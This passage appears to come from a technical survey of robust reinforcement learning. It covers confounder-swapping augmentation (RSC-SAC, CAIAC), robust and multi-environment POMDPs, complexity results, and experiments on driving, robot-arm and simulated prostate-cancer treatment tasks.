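Suppose the current state has brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5, and the algorithm wants to replace the brightness. A sample with values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 scores $0.64/0.49\approx1.3$. One with values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 scores $0.36/0.04=9$, so the algorithm picks it. The modified state has brightness 0.3 and traffic 0.8, a fairly dark road with heavy traffic, which the car may never have encountered.

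The rule can also select a swap that changes almost nothing. A sample with brightness 0.8, traffic 0.79 and speed 0.5 would score 100, because its tiny difference in traffic makes the denominator small.

The model in step 4 must also avoid relying on the same spurious correlation. If it learned to predict traffic from brightness, it would remove the traffic whenever a swap darkened the road. Ding and colleagues therefore give it a matrix of zeros and ones that determines which inputs can affect which outputs. In the cube-lifting task, the inputs are 50 state coordinates and 4 action coordinates, and the outputs are the 50 next-state coordinates and the reward. The matrix has one entry for each input-output pair, or $54\cdot51=2{,}754$ entries.

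The network processes each input coordinate separately before the matrix combines them, so information cannot bypass the matrix. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the number of links. The penalty favours a model that predicts traffic from traffic alone if brightness does not improve the prediction. In Ding and colleagues' illustration of the lifting task, swaps mixed the cubes' colours with or without the matrix, but the cubes' paths across the table kept a realistic shape only with the matrix.

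RSC-SAC trains on an average of recorded and recombined states instead of calculating the RSC-MDP's worst case over confounder distributions, which makes it closer to domain randomisation. It can also recombine only values that have occurred in training. In the four-state environment that motivates the RSC-MDP, the first digit is always 0 during training, so no swap could produce $[1,0]$ or $[1,1]$. RSC-SAC would learn to choose action 0 and fail.

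### When the swap breaks a real link

The algorithm does not check whether a correlation is spurious, so swapping one coordinate at random can produce a state that is unusual but possible, such as heavy traffic at night, or an impossible one, such as a cube that hangs in the air while the gripper is at the other end of the table. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swaps sometimes break real causal links and lower performance, and leave the problem to future work.

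In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues tested the swap in tasks where a robot arm learns from a fixed set of recordings. In one task, the arm had to lift one of four cubes that always stood in a line in training but not in the test. Their version of RSC performed much worse than their own method, CAIAC. In another task, where the arm pushed two cubes and there was no spurious correlation or shift, their RSC did worse than training without added data.

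This is an imperfect test of RSC-SAC because Armengol Urpí and colleagues had to write their own version. No public code was available, and Ding and colleagues' project page lists the code as "coming soon". Their version swapped whole objects rather than single coordinates, which should have produced fewer impossible states. But it also replaced the learned matrix of causal links with a transformer, so some of the failures may come from poor predictions rather than from the swaps.

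CAIAC first checks which objects the robot can affect. For each object $j$ it calculates

$$I_j(s)=\mathbb E_a\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(s'_j|s,a)\,\|\,p(s'_j|s)\bigr),$$

which measures how much the choice of action changes the prediction for that object. If two equally likely actions move a cube to two different places, the result is $\ln2\approx0.69$. For a cube out of reach it is 0. CAIAC swaps only objects with a value below a threshold, and it copies both the present and the next state of the object from another recording. It therefore doesn't have to predict what happens after the swap.

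In a simulated kitchen, the recordings showed each task with the other objects in only a few arrangements. When the test changed the arrangements, CAIAC raised the success rate for moving the kettle from 0.07 to 0.81 and for opening the microwave from 0.01 to 0.75. It hardly helped with the light switch or the hinged cabinet, where its success rates were 0.01 and 0, perhaps because the recordings never showed how to do these tasks from the robot's starting position. This comparison did not include RSC. CAIAC assumes that objects rarely affect one another, which would be wrong for cars in traffic.

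### Other ways to model the hidden cause

*BECAUSE* (2024) argues that the SC-MDP captures only part of the confounding in recorded data. Its own model adds a second hidden variable, which links states to the actions of whoever collected the data. *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts soft actor-critic to correct for hidden confounders during training. In Walker2d, the adapted agent got nearly twice the reward of plain soft actor-critic, averaged over five runs, when trained with a confounder and tested without it. The other main test kept the confounder in place. Both tests are easier than one that reverses the correlation, as happens to the stacking robot when the cube and the plate appear on opposite sides.

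Two other papers let the designer specify which causal mechanisms might change. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses a class of causal models as the uncertainty set, but only for bandits, problems in which actions don't affect later states. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents a shift as an intervention on a causal model and has the agent keep a joint belief about the state and the kind of environment. The value function remains piecewise linear and convex over a finite number of steps, so planning methods that rely on this property in ordinary POMDPs can still work.

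## Models that cover observation error and state shift together

An agent that keeps a joint belief about the state and the kind of environment, as in causal POMDPs, needs a prior probability for each kind. Often the designer knows only ranges, for example that the sensor is right between 60% and 85% of the time and that the wheels slip on at most one step in ten. A robust POMDP lets the designer specify such ranges for both the sensor and the environment.

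### Two kinds of uncertainty in one set

A robust POMDP has the states, actions, observations and rewards of a POMDP, but an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ replaces the exact probabilities. Each member $u$ of the set specifies a transition kernel $p_u(s'|s,a)$ and an observation function $O_u(o|s)$. The agent's policy $\pi$ may use all its past observations and actions. An adversary, which this literature calls nature, follows a rule $\theta$ for picking members of $\mathcal U$, and the designer looks for

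$$\max_\pi\min_\theta J(\pi,\theta).$$

If every $O_u$ reveals the true state, the model is a robust MDP. If the kernel is known and $O_u(\cdot|s)$ may show any state in $B(s)$, the model is essentially an SA-MDP whose agent has memory.

Bovy and colleagues put all the uncertainty into the transitions, which loses no generality because the latest observation can become part of the state. The environment then moves from $(s,o)$ to $(s',o')$ with probability $p_u(s'|s,a)\,O_u(o'|s')$, and the agent sees only $o'$. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) shows that a designer can rewrite a model with a finite list of possible environments so that the environments differ only in transitions and rewards, or only in observations and rewards.

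This rewriting applies to a model that already contains both failures, and it changes what counts as a state, so it does not turn protection against one failure into protection against the other. It cannot make a robust MDP cover sensor errors, because the agent would see $s$ as well as $o$.

### Why one belief is not enough

If the tiger agent's hearing is between 60% and 85% accurate, two agreeing readings justify any belief from 0.69 to 0.97. Opening a door makes sense only when the belief is above 0.9, so the agent can't tell from these readings whether to open one. It could keep the whole range of beliefs by doing one belief update for each member of $\mathcal U$.

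Planning for the worst belief in the set after each observation may be too pessimistic if the sensor's quality is unknown but constant. The worst beliefs after two different observations may come from different members of $\mathcal U$, so the planner prepares for a sensor whose quality changes with the observation.

Bovy and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game in which the agent and nature may each see only part of what happens. Their proof replaces the belief with a quantity that tracks the possible histories and nature's policy. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any finite number of steps, but leave the question open for an unlimited number of steps with discounting.

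### Whether nature's choice is permanent

Bovy and colleagues call a choice that nature cannot revise "sticky". In their delivery drone example, a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, which is full stickiness. Wind has zero stickiness because it changes from one moment to the next. One case in between is a city that tries out several positions for its drone detectors before fixing them for good.

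For example, Kraske and colleagues describe a rover that can cross a sandy corridor if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, but gets stuck in the other two cases. It measures size and then texture, and either reading can be wrong. Suppose all four kinds of sand are equally likely, and crossing is worth 1, a safe detour 0.6 and getting stuck 0. The size reading is wrong with probability 0.2, and the texture reading with some probability $m$ between 0 and 0.3.

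The rover misjudges the sand if exactly one reading is wrong, since two errors cancel. If $m$ is fixed, this happens with probability

$$0.8m+0.2(1-m),$$

which is at most 0.38. If nature can choose $m$ anew after the size reading, it picks 0.3 when that reading was right and 0 when it was wrong. The probability of a misjudgement rises to $0.8\cdot0.3+0.2=0.44$.

A rover that trusts its readings and misjudges with probability $c$ earns $\tfrac12(0.6+1-c)$ on average. That is 0.61 if the error rate is fixed and 0.58 if it can change. The detour always earns 0.6, so the rover should trust its readings in the first case and take the detour in the second, even though the range for $m$ is the same in both.

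The difference arises because the rover uses memory. In a robust MDP with an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the agent needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice when a state recurs. Iyengar proved in 2005 that the value in this case is the same whether nature's choice is fixed or can change. The rover, by contrast, acts on both readings, so the same texture error hurts it after a correct size reading and helps it after a wrong one. Bovy and colleagues give an example with a smaller gap, in which the agent can guarantee 66.7 against a fixed choice and 65.5 against a changing one.

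If the uncertainty set is not rectangular, it can matter whether the transition kernel stays fixed or changes between steps, even when the agent sees the true state. For example, a west wind carries a boat with no rudder from the harbour to an island, and from the island to its home port. An east wind carries it from the harbour straight to the port, but from the island out to sea. The boat gets home under either constant wind, but a west wind followed by an east wind carries it out to sea. Grand-Clément constructs a robust MDP in which a policy has a positive return under every fixed kernel but a return of 0 against an adversary that switches kernels, so testing against one fixed kernel at a time would not reveal this failure.

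In the version that Grand-Clément analyses, the adversary learns the current state only after choosing the kernel for that step. It therefore faces something like a POMDP, and it can choose optimally using only its belief about the current state.

### Who moves first

The value can also depend on whether nature chooses the probabilities before or after it sees the agent's action. In a one-step example by Bovy and colleagues, action $a$ earns 300 with probability $p$, action $b$ earns 300 with probability $1-p$, and $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent moves first, nature sets $p$ to 0.1 after $a$ and to 0.9 after $b$, so every policy earns 30 on average. If nature moves first, the agent can pick an action by tossing a fair coin and earn 150 on average, whatever $p$ is.

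The same distinction separated the shared worst case in an RSC-MDP from a separate worst case for each action. The right order depends on the disturbance. A wheel's wear is already set when the robot chooses which way to turn, so letting nature move second would be needlessly pessimistic. That order suits an opponent who can watch the robot and react.

Bovy and colleagues sorted six earlier works on robust POMDPs by these assumptions. In four of them, nature chooses at every step, after the agent has acted, while in the other two it chooses once, before the agent does. One of the four describes its problem as a single fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm solves for a model that keeps changing. Two correct algorithms can therefore give different values for what looks like the same problem.

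### An environment chosen once

The fully sticky case is simpler if nature picks from a finite list of environments. The designer can then add the environment's index to the hidden state, which gives an ordinary POMDP except that nature chooses the initial belief.

Suppose the agent has two plans. Plan A earns 10 in environment 1 and 2 in environment 2, while plan B earns 4 and 7. Always choosing A guarantees 2, and always choosing B guarantees 4. Nature's worst choice for the agent is to pick environment 1 with probability 5/11, which makes both plans earn about 5.6 on average. The agent can guarantee the same average by choosing A with probability 3/11 and B otherwise.

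Realistic problems have too many plans to list. The algorithm in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* finds the worst initial belief for the plans it has so far, searches for better plans from that belief, and repeats until its upper and lower bounds are nearly equal. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) presents a faster exact algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps. It also describes an inexact method by Galesloot and colleagues that improves a controller with limited memory. Robohub's *learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* illustrates the aim of that method with a robot that must get past a rock whose location it doesn't know.

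In *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, Ahuja (2026) studies an adversary that chooses the distribution of a hidden variable before the episode and then does nothing more. The variable may affect both the transitions and the observations, so it could represent a damaged motor, a faulty camera or both. Ahuja proves that a finite game of this kind has the same value whichever side commits to its strategy first, provided that the agent may randomise. If the adversary may choose any mixture of a few listed distributions, one of the listed distributions is always a worst case for a fixed policy, so a designer can test the policy on those alone.

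The experiments use the game Battleship, where the hidden variable is the layout of the ships. The table gives the number of shots an agent needed to sink all the ships, averaged over three training runs; lower is better.

| Layouts in training | Test on uniformly random layouts | Test on spread-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random only | 90.0 | 100.3 |
| Fixed mixture of random and shifted layouts | 91.3 | 94.5 |
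| Alternating blocks of random and spread-out layouts | 93.3 | 84.4 |

Training on the mixture reduced the gap between the two tests from 10.3 shots to 3.1. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the paper's table contains an impossible figure. For the agent trained only on random layouts, it gives an average of 100.3 shots on spread-out layouts but 100.0 over the worst tenth of those games. The agents also played much worse than simple scripted players.

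These tests used layouts that Ahuja had specified in advance. A learned adversary was less successful. In four of nine training rounds, its layouts were easier for the agent than random ones. However, it is uncertain which layouts were really harder in any round. The largest difference was 3.2 shots on a 100-square board, and under the paper's deliberately conservative statistical bound, a difference of about 36 shots would be needed to tell with 95% confidence.

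### When nobody knows how large the set should be

Designers usually can't list the possible environments, so they have to estimate the ranges from data. Under partial observation, those data mix the effects of observation error and state shift. Suppose the can-collecting robot's gauge shows "low" after 26% of searches that began with a full battery. The gauge could be perfect and the battery drain on 26% of searches, or the battery could drain on 20% of them and the gauge be wrong 10% of the time, since $0.2\cdot0.9+0.8\cdot0.1=0.26$.

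Reading the gauge twice before the next action would help to tell the two explanations apart. Two readings from a perfect gauge always match, while two readings from a gauge with independent errors at a rate of 10% differ 18% of the time. But a gauge that sticks would repeat its error, and the two explanations would again look alike.

Kraske and colleagues look for the largest drift $\delta$ in the observation probabilities that a finished policy can tolerate, so they don't have to set a range in advance. The designer then only has to judge whether the real sensor could drift by more than $\delta$. An observation that never occurs in the nominal model stays impossible, so the result does not cover a sensor that starts to give an entirely new reading.

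They solve the problem for a sensor error that is fixed and for one that can depend on the agent's history. There are infinitely many histories, but a policy with finite memory treats all histories that lead to the same memory node alike, so the worst error only needs to depend on the true state, the action and the node. An algorithm can find this error in polynomial time.

The calculation splits each step in two. First the true state changes according to the nominal probabilities. Then the observation moves the controller to its next node, with probabilities that nature can shift by up to $\delta$. Merging the two parts and putting ranges on the combined probabilities would also let nature move probability from one true state to another, a real state shift that sensor error cannot produce directly.

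If the sensor error is fixed, the same unknown probability appears at several nodes, and nature must choose one value for all of them. No polynomial algorithm exists for this version unless P = NP, and the known method may take exponential time. The worst-case loss in the history-dependent version is an upper bound on the loss in this one, because a nature with more freedom can do at least as much damage. On three standard problems, a random search among fixed errors found losses as large as this bound, so the extra freedom made no difference there.

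The largest problem, a version of RockSample with 16,385 states and a 47-node controller, took about 31 minutes on a desktop computer. A version with 2,305 states took 8 seconds. These times are for checking one policy against observation errors alone, assuming the transition probabilities are exact.

### How much harder the problem becomes

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) compares planning in one known environment with planning for the worst of several. The table covers problems with a fixed number of steps.

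| What the agent observes | One known environment | Worst of several environments |
|---|---|---|
| The true state at every step | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| The true state with some probability, otherwise nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Noisy observations in general | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The largest increase in complexity is in the first row. An agent that sees the true state but doesn't know which environment it is in has to infer the environment from what happens, which makes its problem as hard as a general POMDP. The problem is just as hard if the transitions are known and the environments differ only in which label the agent sees for each state. An agent that observes nothing cannot learn which environment it is in, so having several possible environments doesn't add this difficulty. A general POMDP already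 has this worst-case complexity, though adding environments may still slow practical algorithms considerably.

Limiting the agent's memory makes planning easier in a robust POMDP, but less so than in an ordinary POMDP. Many of these restricted problems are NP-complete for ordinary POMDPs, but for robust POMDPs they are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* that even measuring how good a policy is can be difficult, because it requires finding nature's best response to the policy.

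### Two worst cases at once

The earlier rover example can also show how much reward an agent gives up by guarding against both failures. Let the texture error $c$ be nominally 0.1, with the worst case still 0.3 and fixed. Suppose sand that should be passable traps the rover with probability $t$, nominally 0 but possibly as high as 0.1. A rover that acts on its readings then earns $\tfrac12[0.6+(1-c)(1-t)]$ on average.

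| What the designer guards against | Value of trusting the readings | Value of the detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.60 | Trust the readings |
| Texture errors | 0.61 | 0.60 | Trust the readings |
| Softer sand | 0.63 | 0.60 | Trust the readings |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.60 | Take the detour |

Only the two dangers together justify the detour. If neither occurs, the detour loses 0.07 compared with trusting the readings.

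That caution is sensible only if both can happen together. Suppose dew makes the texture harder to read but also firms up the sand. On a damp morning the texture error is 0.3 and $t$ is 0, and on a dry one the error is 0.1 and $t$ is 0.1. A set that lists the two ranges separately still includes a texture error of 0.3 with $t$ at 0.1. A set that links the two values through the dew excludes that combination. The guaranteed value of trusting the readings then rises to 0.61, so the rover should cross whenever they indicate passable sand.

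## Experiments that test both kinds of disturbance

The rover's best action can be calculated by hand, but how a trained neural network will respond to a disturbance absent from its training can only be found by experiment. The experiment needs at least three agents, each tested under both kinds of disturbance: one trained without disturbances, one trained against false observations and one trained against changed transitions.

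Suppose that under one disturbance the unprotected agent earns 40 points, an agent trained against that disturbance earns 80, and an agent trained against the other kind earns 50. Training against the same disturbance adds 40 points and training against the other kind adds 10, so the carry-over is 25%. A negative carry-over means that the agent trained against the other kind earns less than the unprotected agent.

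### Eight tasks with a changed pattern

Ding and colleagues built four tasks in the driving simulator Carla and four in the robot-arm simulator Robosuite. They compared plain SAC with RSC-SAC, which trains on recombined states, and with ATLA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies its observations. They scaled the rewards so that plain SAC earns 1 in the nominal environment. The table gives the rewards after the environment changes.

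| Pattern in training | Change in the test | Plain SAC | ATLA | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy roads by day, empty roads at night | Reversed | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| The other car always accelerates | It slows down to block the agent | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Pedestrians cross on green | They cross on red | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | Reversed | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
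| Green cube on the left, red cube on the right | Reversed | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Cube and plate on the same side | Opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| The slant of a dirty patch indicates where a cube is | Reversed | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Low handle on a near door, high handle on a far one | Reversed | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

The tasks cover both kinds of shift in the true state. Swapping the colours of the cubes changes which states the arm encounters, and making a car brake instead of accelerate changes what happens next in a familiar state.

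Averaged over the eight tasks, ATLA earned 0.39, plain SAC 0.40 and RSC-SAC 0.91, so ATLA's training against observation attacks gave practically no protection against these shifts. The gap between ATLA and plain SAC exceeded the spread of both methods' results on only two tasks. ATLA earned 0.20 less with the pedestrians and 0.20 more with the doors.

ATLA also started with lower rewards, between 0.88 and 0.99 in the nominal environment. In the task with trucks and motorcycles, it lost 0.36 to the shift and plain SAC lost 0.37, so its lower final reward comes from its lower starting reward. ATLA lost less than plain SAC on six of the eight tasks, though the average losses were close (0.54 against 0.60). Training against false observations may have reduced the loss slightly, but it did not leave the agent with more reward.

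Two other baselines labelled "robust MDP" did even worse, averaging 0.31 and 0.32. This is weak evidence against robust MDPs, because these baselines only add Gaussian or uniform noise to states from the nominal environment. Qiao and colleagues also replace a changed kernel with perturbed next states, but they then use the lowest value among those states. The baselines instead train on an average over random noise, and adding a little noise to the states of a quiet night never produces those of a busy night.

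Some of the other comparisons are uninformative for a different reason. DBC, a method that tries to learn which differences between states matter for the reward, earned 0.01 on the door task even before the shift. Unlike ATLA, which had learned all eight tasks, DBC had not learned this one, so its failure after the shift can't be used to judge how well it handles shifts.

RSC-SAC's lead is far larger than the spread on most tasks, but the tasks suit it. Ding and colleagues designed both the method and the tests, and the method replaces one coordinate of a state with a value from another state, which is close to the change that most of the tests make. The states are also short lists of 12 to 110 numbers. An agent that drove from camera images would have no single coordinate for brightness or traffic to swap. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the algorithm only on low-dimensional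 states and suggest extending it with generative models.

The paper tested whether a simpler change would be enough by adding a penalty to SAC that encourages the network to ignore inputs. The penalty improved performance when one of the paired features was irrelevant, such as the colour of a cube, but not when the agent needed both features. In the task with the other car, removing any one of three parts of RSC-SAC reduced its reward from 1.02 to between 0.41 and 0.66, still well above plain SAC's 0.13.

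RSC-SAC's performance also depended on the share of training data it modified. It did well before and after the shift when that share was between 20% and 70%. At 1% it behaved like plain SAC, and above 80% it did badly in both environments.

### Random noise in the lifting task

Ding and colleagues also ran what may be the reverse test. They trained agents to lift the cube in the nominal environment, then tested them with added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1.

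| Method | No noise | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| SAC trained with noise of 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| SAC trained with noise of 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

With the smaller noise, RSC-SAC gained 0.17 over plain SAC, which is 89% of the 0.19 gained by the agent trained with exactly that noise. With the larger noise, no method helped much. The agent trained with noise of that size had the lowest reward, but the spreads of 0.15 to 0.23 are too wide to rank the four agents.

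Ding and colleagues write that they added random noise to the test environments, but it is unclear whether the arm received a wrong position for the cube or the cube itself moved. They introduce the test as one of the random perturbations common in work on robust MDPs, which suggests that the cube moved, though noise is usually easier to add to an observation than to a physics simulation. If the noise changed only the observation, then protection against a confounder shift carried over almost completely to small sensor errors. If it changed the true state, the test compares two kinds of real state shift and does not measure protection against sensor errors. The test did not include ATLA, which would have been the most interesting method here.

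### Robust Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues argue that researchers often test robust policies in one-off environments that can be too closely fitted to the proposed algorithm. *Robust Gymnasium* is meant to be a common alternative. It has separate disruptors for observations, actions and the environment, each of which can act at random or as an adversary. The environment disruptor can change the robot, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or its surroundings, for example by adding a second, obstructing arm. Users can choose how often a disruptor acts and combine several of them, so a robot could have a noisy sensor and a changed workspace in the same run.

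The main experiments do not use this option to compare the two failures. They tested PPO and SAC with noise on observations, actions and rewards, and four other methods in changed environments: ATLA, DBC, RSC-SAC and OMPO, which was designed for changing dynamics. Since the two groups share no algorithm, the results cannot show whether a method that resists one kind of disturbance also resists the other.

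On the running robot HalfCheetah, PPO's reward fell quickly when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 affected its observations or actions. It fell further when the noise appeared only after training. On the four-legged Ant, Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as the adversary, which received the robot's state and reward and returned a falsified state. These attacks reduced PPO's reward more than uniform noise did, and attacking every 100 steps reduced it more than attacking every 500.

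For the changed environments, one test let gravity and wind vary as training went on. Gravity followed the formula

$$g_i=14.715+4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i),$$

where $i$ counts the training steps, so it swung between the normal 9.81 and twice that value. OMPO earned much less under these conditions than in an environment that stayed the same. On versions of the door and lifting tasks, RSC-SAC was steadier than ATLA and DBC.

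That last result agrees with the table above but adds less support than it seems to. The changes were present in both training and testing, so the agents could learn about them. The experiment therefore measures how well a method learns in a varying environment, which is an easier test than an unfamiliar shift. The tasks also come from the earlier work on RSC-SAC, and two of that method's developers, Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi, helped to create *Robust Gymnasium*.

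### Cancer treatment with unreliable blood tests and changing tumours

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent against each kind of disturbance and tested each agent under both kinds. The agents decide when to give the drug abiraterone to simulated patients with advanced prostate cancer.

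The drug suppresses some cancer cells, but others are resistant. Continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells, which had been competing with the resistant ones, and the resistant cells then take over. Adaptive therapy therefore pauses treatment while the tumour is small. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors stopped the drug when PSA (prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker of tumour size) fell below half its initial value, and resumed it when PSA returned to its initial value. The median time until the cancer progressed was more than twice as long as in a separate group of patients on continuous treatment.

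The simulator tracks the number of sensitive cells $S$ and resistant cells $R$:

$$\frac{dS}{d\tau}=r_S S\Bigl(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\Bigr),\qquad\frac{dR}{d\tau}=r_R R\Bigl(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\Bigr).$$

Here $u$ is 1 during treatment and 0 during a break, $r_S$ and $r_R$ are growth rates, and $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells the body can support. With $\lambda=0.95$, treatment reduces this limit for the sensitive cells to 5% of its normal value. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how strongly the sensitive cells suppress the growth of the resistant ones. When $\alpha$ has its nominal value of 6, a small resistant population stops growing once the sensitive cells reach a sixth of $\kappa$. If $\alpha$ were 2, the sensitive cells would have to reach half of $\kappa$.

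Each month, for up to 65 months, the agent decides whether to treat. It earns 1 for every month before the tumour exceeds its initial size by 20%, so its total reward is the number of months without progression. It sees PSA relative to the initial value, which reflects the total $S+R$ but not the proportions of $S$ and $R$. The agents are trained with PPO and use recurrent networks, so they can take past readings into account. Every policy must treat whenever the measured PSA is at or above its initial value.

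To model measurement errors, Xie and colleagues add a random number between −0.2 and 0.2 to the logarithm of the PSA ratio, so readings range from 82% to 122% of the correct value. They draw a new error each month. The error affects the tumour only through the treatment decision, so it is an observation perturbation. It is an average-case disturbance with a known distribution, as in a POMDP, rather than the worst-case disturbance of an SA-MDP.

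The experiment models shifts in the disease by multiplying $\alpha$ and the growth rates by factors from a list of 32 pairs, which let $\alpha$ range from about 2 to 18. Each month an adversary picks the pair with probability $\rho$; otherwise the pair is drawn at random. One agent trained against such an adversary with $\rho=0.25$. Because the agent cannot see the mix of cells, its problem is a robust POMDP in which nature picks a new pair each month, before the agent acts.

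The next table gives the average number of months without progression for 1,000 simulated patients. Each result for a trained agent is an average over three training runs.

| Policy | Nominal model | Errors in PSA | Shift, $\rho=0$ | Shift, $\rho=0.25$ | Shift, $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Rule from the pilot trial | 29.6 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 11.7 |
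| Agent trained without disturbances | 50.4 | 33.0 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 17.5 |
| Agent trained with PSA errors | 45.9 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 18.8 |
| Agent trained with disease shifts | 48.8 | 38.7 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 23.3 |

Measurement errors shortened the time to progression under the unprotected agent by 17 months. They also raised, from 0.2% to 14.4%, the share of patients whose cancer progressed more than three months earlier than it would have under continuous treatment. For the agent trained with such errors, the share was 2.0%. With these errors, the rule from the pilot trial lost nearly all its advantage over continuous treatment.

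Each protected agent did best under the disturbance it had trained against, but also gained some protection against the other, and this carry-over was larger for the agent trained with disease shifts. Under errors in PSA, that agent gained 5.7 months over the unprotected one, about half of the 11.5 months gained by training with PSA errors. Under disease shifts, the agent trained with PSA errors gained between 1.3 and 1.8 months, 19% to 24% of the gain from training with disease shifts. The first result held in all three training runs, but the second is less certain, especially at $\rho=1$, where the unprotected agent's runs ranged from 14.9 to 21.5 months.

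The carry-over probably occurs because both disturbances can make the tumour outgrow the limit during a break. A tumour at 120% of its initial size can produce a reading of 98%, which is too low to trigger the compulsory restart. An agent trained on fast-growing tumours has reason to resume treatment early, which also helps when the reading is too low. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation. The agent trained with PSA errors has learned to rely less on single readings, but it has never been trained on a tumour whose sensitive cells barely hold back the resistant ones.

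The size of the carry-over depends on the patients and the training. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues trained agents on a broader simulated population, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8, and tested them on 32 patients modelled on clinical records. The carry-over from disease shifts to PSA errors was only a third. From PSA errors to disease shifts, it was 7% at $\rho=0$ and 47% at $\rho=0.25$. At $\rho=1$, the agent trained with PSA errors did best, with 22.0 months, while three agents trained with different amounts of disease shift reached 20.0 to 21.2 months.

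The broader population had already exposed every agent to different values of $\alpha$, which may have helped. But the agent trained on that population without disturbances reached only 13.6 months, so variety among the patients alone cannot explain the result.

Errors in PSA and changes in the disease have no common unit, so part of the asymmetry may come from the sizes that Xie and colleagues chose for them. Some of the protection also depends on the particular list of 32 pairs. On a new list, the advantage of the agent trained with disease shifts over the unprotected one at $\rho=1$ shrank from 5.8 months to 1.9. Independent monthly errors are also a mild test. In some patients, a scan shows that the cancer has progressed although PSA has not risen, and this kind of error would mislead the agent in the same direction month after month.

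Xie and colleagues recommend training against disease shifts by default and adding PSA errors where they are a concern. However, they tested the two disturbances separately and trained no agent against both. Their results don't show how any of these agents would treat a patient whose tumour grows faster than expected while the PSA test reads too low.
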